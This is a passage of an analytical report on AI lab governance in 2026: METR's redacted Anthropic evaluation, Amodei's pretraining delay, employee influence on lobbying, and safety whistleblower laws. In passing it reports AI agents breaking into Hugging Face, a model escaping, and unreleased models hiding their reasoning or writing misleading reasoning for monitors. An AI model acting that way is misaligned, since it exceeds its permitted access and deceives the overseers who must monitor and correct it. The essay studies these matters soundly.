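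The redactions kept the evidence from Parliament too. On 27 November, a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the missing material. In her reply, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to provide the unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of how to speed up AI research could easily help others do so. It is also convenient, because Anthropic would rather keep its methods from competitors, and letting a few officials read the report in confidence might have avoided much of the danger.

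METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety work, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The result would have been strong evidence of the safety team's standing within the company. The same lack of data on how computing power was divided made it hard to verify OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team.

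METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work, apart from free use of its models. But it needs the company's permission to return, and it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. One of its staff had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. METR is independent but relies partly on the company's goodwill, and it has no power to stop a model.

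### The delay and the waiting period

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, argued that AI developers need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. Anthropic had taken or was about to take three measures of its own:

- It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.
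- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment.

The training delay was meant to give Anthropic time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted it. That makes the delay unusual. Microsoft stopped work on Windows after the Code Red and Nimda worms, and OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

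Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The model's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

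The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so it can start training in January with better methods than it had in November and recover most of the lost time. Its customers may still have to wait several weeks longer for the model. The delay could therefore cost Anthropic a lot of money while doing little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI.

Lifland expects more from the waiting period, estimating that if Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout the coming acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, so Anthropic's wait is less than a quarter of what he recommends for everyone. A longer wait would put Anthropic at a disadvantage if its competitors had none, so a voluntary measure like this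 depends heavily on what rivals do.

### The case for a delay that gains three days

The forecast of 2 to 3 days leaves out most of what the delay was supposed to achieve. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't get them back or switch off the copies, so it makes sense to fix the security before the weights exist. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the model turned out just as capable and arrived on the same day. That depends on what Anthropic does with the time, which outsiders can't yet judge.

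The delay also gives Anthropic practice at holding back a training run. A company without that practice would have to work out during an emergency what to do with the staff and chips it had reserved for the run. Lifland similarly values the 14-day wait partly as a rehearsal for longer ones.

Amodei argues that good practices spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also objects that by staying near the front, Anthropic encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. GPT-3 had that effect, and Amodei had argued for building it on safety grounds.

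Lifland would go much further. He thinks developers should pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume slowly only if the talks fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree mostly about how long it would take to learn to make such systems safe. A six-week delay would help if that takes a year or two, but would make almost no difference if it takes ten years.

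### Whose decision was it?

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He did not state the standard in that passage or say who had proposed it. The company's policy no longer contained the promise to pause that might once have forced the decision, so someone had to choose to stop. Google's error budgets, by contrast, trigger a freeze automatically.

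The safety staff may well have had influence. In August Anthropic insisted that it did not need to slow down, but by November it was delaying its schedule by several weeks to do what a safety team would ask for. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work, which is harder to undo than a postponed start date. But other things had changed since August. METR had reported its findings, the company had met its own warning threshold, and public pressure had grown after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

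Amodei may also have needed little persuading. He has worked on AI safety since at least 2016, so Anthropic's chief executive can sometimes be on the cautious side himself. In that case the safety team doesn't have to overrule anyone, but its position depends on him staying in the job and not changing his mind. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before the essay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and he now answers to many more investors.

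On the public evidence, the delay looks more like the chief executive's discretion than the safety team's authority. January should be more informative. Amodei has said that Anthropic would postpone the run again if necessary. If the staff responsible for security report that they aren't ready, and Anthropic keeps waiting while a competitor releases a better model, that will be much stronger evidence that those staff can stop a training run.

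## Researchers, executives and policy staff in 2026

Researchers at AI developers can't order a training delay, as a chief executive can. What their companies tell governments is the policy team's job, and researchers have no formal say in it, but in 2026 many of them tried to change it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), which Axios published on 2 October, describes some researchers as nearly as influential as Altman and Amodei in the debate over AI regulation.

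### The petition

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" this progress. They wanted the means to slow down later, because no company or country wants to do so alone. They did not call for an immediate pause.

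The list had 1,134 signatures that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 by the next day. Many signatories were capabilities researchers or senior executives, including Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division.

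Given who signed it, the petition was hardly a revolt. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it from their official accounts. Meta was more divided. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his opposition the same day, according to 虎嗅网's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026).

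The petition is weak evidence of influence because it did not ask companies to give up anything. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, added a comment that he would like developers to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. The petition was useful to politicians, though. In August Senator Bernie Sanders quoted its warning in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, and demanded that they pause AI development, which the petition had not asked for.

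### Brockman's second donation

Employees had a clearer effect on a political donation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections. Leading the Future said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, but Brockman backed out. He said he had donated in a personal capacity, but some employees saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

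In May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of OpenAI's policy staff, to explain the company's links to the super PAC Leading the Future. One of them told Transformer that the meeting was tense (*OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed for staff a public statement saying that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*). Ten days after the statement came out, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how much the super PAC had distracted them, and that he had no plans to give more.

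Brockman's message is good evidence that staff influenced the decision, because he made the decision and mentioned its effect on staff, and the message became public only in September. But the super PAC had expected the money by the end of March, before the meeting with Lehane, so he may already have been hesitating. He also didn't say the employees were right about regulation.

The decision did little damage to Leading the Future, which had received $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that supports candidates who want tighter safety rules (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given to Leading the Future. Employees had much more effect by making the donation awkward for Brockman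 than they could have had by trying to outspend him.

### Who changed OpenAI's position on state laws?

OpenAI also changed its lobbying. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped push the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said internal debate was a good thing, but that "what we're seeing in our own technology" ultimately drove the company's positions.

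OpenAI's explanation fits its change of position on SB 53, a California AI safety law that it had opposed in 2025. In August 2026 the company asked the state to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* that OpenAI wanted developers to be required to monitor their most advanced models during training and testing. The request matched OpenAI's own recent failure to monitor the model that escaped in July.

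But employees were already complaining about OpenAI's policy work in May, two months before the company disclosed the break-in. The break-in may have given executives a reason to accept what staff had been asking for.

Sources close to the companies gave Curi another explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it in their favour. These explanations may all be partly true. No public evidence shows that OpenAI would have opposed any particular bill if its researchers had kept quiet.

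### Why executives listen to researchers

Very few people know how to train the largest models, and developers compete fiercely to hire them. In 2025 the most sought-after researchers received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If one resigns over a policy, the company loses their skills, a rival may gain them, and the researcher can tell a large audience on X why they left. Executives therefore have to weigh the benefit of a lobbying position against the risk of losing people the company needs. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers.

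Researchers at Eastern complied with the health physicists because they trusted them and found them useful. The AI researchers' influence depends more on the company's fear of losing them, so they don't need a friendly relationship with the policy team to have it. This also gives more influence to people who make models better. A company that loses a leading capabilities researcher may fall behind within months, while the loss of a safety researcher may have no visible effect until something goes wrong. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, reported the day before Curi's article, showed that the fear of losing researchers didn't protect all of them.

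The researchers' bargaining power may also be temporary. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios. If AI takes over more of the research as well, companies will have less reason to fear resignations.

### The complaint in Washington

Policymakers were frustrated that AI companies opposed proposals at some points and supported them at others, according to Curi. One source close to the Trump administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it was no longer a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner and citing the safety accord it had signed with the president on 29 September.

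Both sources are interested parties. Someone who wanted OpenAI's help against regulation would regret its change of position, and the White House had reason to praise a company that had just signed its accord. But the complaint is about a real problem for policy staff. A lobbyist who promises the company's support can't negotiate well if researchers may overturn the promise a week later. Anthropic had a similar problem when its researchers complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

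A company that discovers its models can break into other companies' servers ought to reconsider what it tells lawmakers, even if that means contradicting its earlier position. It could avoid some confusion by involving researchers before the policy team takes a public position.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but did not accuse either company of faking it. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to build such powerful AI.

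Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning AI much smarter than people. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising highly capable AI, said that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating such dangers to raise their valuations. That accusation is hard to apply to Coxon, because he gave up his job.

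Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment that outsiders can't check. His statement about the missing plan is more useful evidence, because his job includes knowing whether such a plan exists.

### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' newest models could ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

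OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to its delayed pretraining run. Mills doesn't say how many of the sources were employees or what share of staff agreed with them, so the report can't show how common these doubts are.

One proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in supports that objection, since the model responsible was unreleased. Without a launch date, safety staff would also lose what has usually been their best chance to stop something. Customers and independent researchers would have fewer chances to find faults, while the company could still use the model to build its successor.

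### Should worried staff leave?

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an essay called *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, had already said that it was not rational at that point for anyone to do capabilities research at a leading developer. Mowshowitz quotes his comment in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

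Many employees think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, no matter what the others do. Irving replied that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. Suppose two companies are racing, and each values winning at 100, coming second at 40, and a catastrophe at 0. If there is no catastrophe, a company gets 70 on average when both race, since each has an even chance of winning, and 40 if it stops.

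| | Lower danger | Higher danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if both race | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if one stops | 5% | 20% |
| Value of racing | 63 | 28 |
| Value of stopping | 38 | 32 |

In the second case a purely selfish company should stop even if its rival doesn't, but only because stopping removes most of the danger. If stopping reduced the chance of catastrophe only from 60% to 55%, it would be worth 18 and racing would still be better. One company among several may well have that little effect, and one researcher almost certainly does. Irving also argued that each person or company that stops makes it easier for others to follow, which would increase the effect of stopping. Mowshowitz did not fully agree, but was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

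Safety staff have better reasons to stay than capabilities staff do. They can study unreleased models, which caused the worst incidents of 2026, and get a fix into a product without having to persuade the company from outside. They may also influence colleagues who would otherwise rarely hear an objection. They can discover and report wrongdoing that an outsider would never see. If they leave, the company may replace them with people who worry less.

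The point about replacements also weakens the case for staying. If the next applicant would do the job almost as well, a resignation does little harm, and the researcher could do neglected work elsewhere. Safety staff also make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit and sell. People who spend years among optimistic colleagues, with much of their wealth in company shares, may gradually stop noticing what would once have alarmed them. The high pay and status of these jobs may also make the arguments for staying seem more convincing.

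The economist Albert Hirschman described a similar choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Complaints carry more weight when the person complaining could leave, but if an organisation's strongest critics all leave, nobody is left to complain. Coxon's warning was harder to dismiss because Hubinger and Marks were still at Anthropic and agreed with him. Staying seems most defensible for people who have real access to decisions and have decided in advance what would make them resign.

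### What outside rules give safety staff

Some laws now protect employees who report problems, so leaving is less often the only way to object. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Employers may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

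If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, SB 53 also requires the company to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law's list of who can receive protected reports does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The law might not cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon, although other California laws protect staff in general who report lawbreaking.

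Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Safety staff could show an auditor evidence their managers had ignored, and a manager can't reassign or dismiss the auditor's staff. However, the audits don't start until 2028, and more than one version of a model could come out between audits, since OpenAI can release two versions of Astra within three months.

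The White House accord will take effect sooner. Brockman was one of six technology executives who signed it, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitments are voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety teams. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.
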